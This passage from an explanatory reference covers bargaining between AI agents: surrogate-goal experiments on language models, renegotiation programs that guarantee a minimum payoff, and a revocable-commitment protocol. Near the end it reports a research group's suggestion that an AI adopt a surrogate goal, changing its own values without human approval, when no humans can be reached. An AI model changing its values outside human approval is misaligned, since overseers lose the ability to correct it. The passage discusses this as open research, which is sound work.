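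Alice must believe that the agent treats the two threats alike. If she suspects that it would ignore a threat to burn money, she will threaten to run the advertisements instead. Even if she believes that it treats them alike, she has no reason to prefer the harmless threat. Bob could give her a reason by making his agent slightly less likely to give in to the harmful threat. But this would also change how the agent responds to someone who doesn't understand surrogate goals and makes a harmful threat.

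Oesterheld and colleagues tried to give language models a surrogate goal of this kind, using 101 scenarios that each paired an ordinary threat with an equally costly threat to burn money. Simply instructing the model worked poorly, but using three separate prompts worked much better. With the first prompt, the model checks whether the message contains a surrogate threat. With the second, it rewrites any such threat as an ordinary one, and with the third, it responds to the rewritten version. The model doesn't see the original threat when it responds, so it can't take the threat less seriously for being harmless. Training the model on examples worked about as well as the three prompts at making it respond to both kinds of threat in the same way.

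The three-prompt method also had the fewest side effects. It changed the models' responses to decisions about preventing money from being burned, with no threat involved, by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 points for trained models. The experiments show that a developer can make a model respond to the two threats in nearly the same way, at least when it can only give in or refuse. However, the experiments used models that are now old, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and didn't test whether real threateners would believe in the surrogate goal and switch to harmless threats.

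### A guaranteed minimum

Players may still disagree about which SPI to use. After a clash in Chicken, for example, both drivers would rather have payoffs of 4, 1 or 1, 4 than crash, but they would choose different ones. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé offer a partial solution in which each player submits a program that can renegotiate:

1. Each program contains a default program, which makes the player's original demands.
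2. If both programs can renegotiate, they work out what their defaults would do against each other.
3. Each lists the outcomes it would accept instead, all of them at least as good for both players as the default result. The list can depend on the other player's program.
4. If the lists overlap, a rule picks the best outcome in the overlap, or one of the best if there are several. If they don't overlap, both play their defaults.

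DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, players can always choose programs that guarantee each of them a minimum payoff and that they like at least as much as any alternative. A player's minimum is the lowest payoff they get in any Pareto-optimal outcome. In Chicken, this is 1, the payoff for swerving when the other driver dares.

If both drivers dare by default, the first can add to her list every outcome that gives her between 1 and 4 and gives the other driver exactly 1, and he can do the same for her. Their lists then overlap where both get 1, so the drivers settle there instead of getting −5. They could do this with a shared lottery in which both crash one time in four and otherwise both swerve. Neither has offered the other more than the 1 available from giving way, so neither gives the other a new reason to hold out.

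This guarantee is useful when conflict is worse for a player than giving the other side everything it wants. It adds nothing in the dispute at the start of this reference, where the pie is worth 10 and fighting for it is worth 3 to each side. One Pareto-optimal outcome there gives a player nothing, so her guaranteed minimum is 0, less than the 3 she gets by fighting.

Even if the players renegotiate many times and both gain in every round, they may end up barely above the minimum. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that this can happen when each player makes only tiny concessions because she expects the other to concede almost everything by the last round.

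The proof also assumes that players are certain nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate, or for adding the fallback outcomes to their lists. It requires an indifferent player to choose the program that is more willing to renegotiate. It also assumes that the players submit their programs at the same time, know each other's payoffs, and can read each other's programs exactly. In a game where one side moves first, its decision to offer renegotiation could reveal private information, and DiGiovanni and colleagues leave that case open.

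### Would a fallback encourage higher demands?

The fallback in Chicken has a problem like that of the airbags. Suppose each driver thinks there is an even chance that the other will dare. Without a fallback, swerving is worth 2 and daring is worth −0.5, so both swerve and get 3. If each is sure that a clash will lead to the fallback, daring is worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5, so both make daring their default and get 1 instead of 3. The prospect of a fallback could therefore make both players worse off. This doesn't contradict the proof, which compares programs with the same defaults.

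The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AIs, treats this as an open problem in its research agenda of April 2026. It expects agents to accept an SPI only if doing so doesn't encourage the other side to demand more. The agenda considers two ways to make this precise:

- Under participation independence, an agent makes the same demands whether or not the other side takes part in the SPI.
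- Under foreknowledge independence, an agent's demands also don't depend on whether it expected the other side to take part.

The renegotiating drivers satisfy the first condition, since each program has the same default whatever the other program does. They fail the second, because they chose to dare only after learning that a fallback would be available. Foreknowledge independence is much harder to establish. Someone who expects to give an AI a surrogate goal in 20 years could spend those years making bolder decisions, including decisions about how to train the AI. By the time the other side inspects the AI, the AI's demands may already reflect those decisions.

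The order of decisions may therefore matter. If an AI adopts a surrogate goal first and then decides what to demand, it still cares about the threats that its demands may provoke. If its developers choose the demands first, knowing that the surrogate goal will protect them, they have less reason to keep the demands moderate. The Center doesn't yet know whether other agents would insist on foreknowledge independence, and it calls both definitions provisional.

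Another open question in the agenda is whether the 2024 proof still holds under weaker assumptions. An agent might judge from crude signs, without reading another agent's program, that the other is likely to accept an SPI, and so bargain more aggressively with it. Another difficulty, which the agenda attributes to Oesterheld, is that an SPI improves on the default, but agents may have other options. Aliceland may prefer the agreement without armies to leaving everything to its commission, but it may prefer even more to commit to sending its army whatever Bobbesia does.

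The Center thinks that capable AIs will probably use SPIs without outside help, but worries that people or early AIs could accidentally rule them out. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval as a precaution. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests letting an AI adopt a surrogate goal without approval if it can't reach any humans. It plans to test whether current models endorse commitments that would rule out SPIs, and has found that most models reason poorly about SPIs even with a lot of help.

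### Commitments that can be taken back

An agent might try to avoid a clash by committing to demand 60% of a resource unless it finds that someone else has made an incompatible commitment. But others could exploit this by demanding more, which gives it a reason to make its own commitment unconditional. A protocol called Boomerang tries to prevent this by letting only the later of two agents make its decision conditional. It needs a shared system for recording commitments, such as a blockchain or a powerful international body, and works as follows:

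1. An agent publishes a commitment, which becomes binding only after a fixed period, say one minute.
2. During that minute the agent decides whether to keep or revoke it. It submits the decision in a coded form that nobody else can read and that it can't change later.
3. After the minute is up, the agent reveals the decision. Anyone who learns the decision earlier can cancel the commitment.
4. If two commitments clash, the agent that published later may make its decision depend on what the earlier agent decided. The earlier agent may not do the same.

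Suppose Alice throws out her steering wheel one second into a game of Chicken, and Bob throws out his a second later, before he has seen what she did. Ordinarily they would crash. Under the protocol, Bob can decide to revoke his commitment if Alice keeps hers. She keeps it, so she dares and gets 4 while he swerves and gets 1. He could still insist on daring in the hope that she will back down, but he has a safer option that she lacks.

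Another rule lets Bob make a new commitment that Alice's decision can depend on. For example, he might commit to swerving and paying her 1.5 if she gives up daring. Both would then swerve, and after the payment Alice would get 4.5 and Bob 1.5, so both would gain.

The protocol still allows a race to publish first, but it aims to confine that race to the very beginning and make the result less destructive. Several of its rules could start new races, however. The waiting period has a fixed length because agents would compete to end it early if they could. They might also hurry to submit their coded decisions, because a quick decision suggests that the agent won't back down. The designer would address this by accepting decisions only after part of the period has passed. Offers such as Bob's create another contest, since Alice can keep rejecting them in the hope of a better one until there is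 too little time left to agree.

An agent could also get around the secrecy rule by announcing its decision and paying a trusted third party to submit it in coded form. As long as the third party reveals nothing, nobody can get the commitment cancelled by proving that the announcement was true, but the other side may still believe the announcement.

The designer thinks adoption would be the hardest part, because agents that can bind themselves more easily elsewhere have no reason to accept a waiting period. It might be easier to set up such a system before anyone knows who will be able to commit fastest. Even then, it could only help agents that share a record of who committed first, and agents that bargain acausally have no such record.
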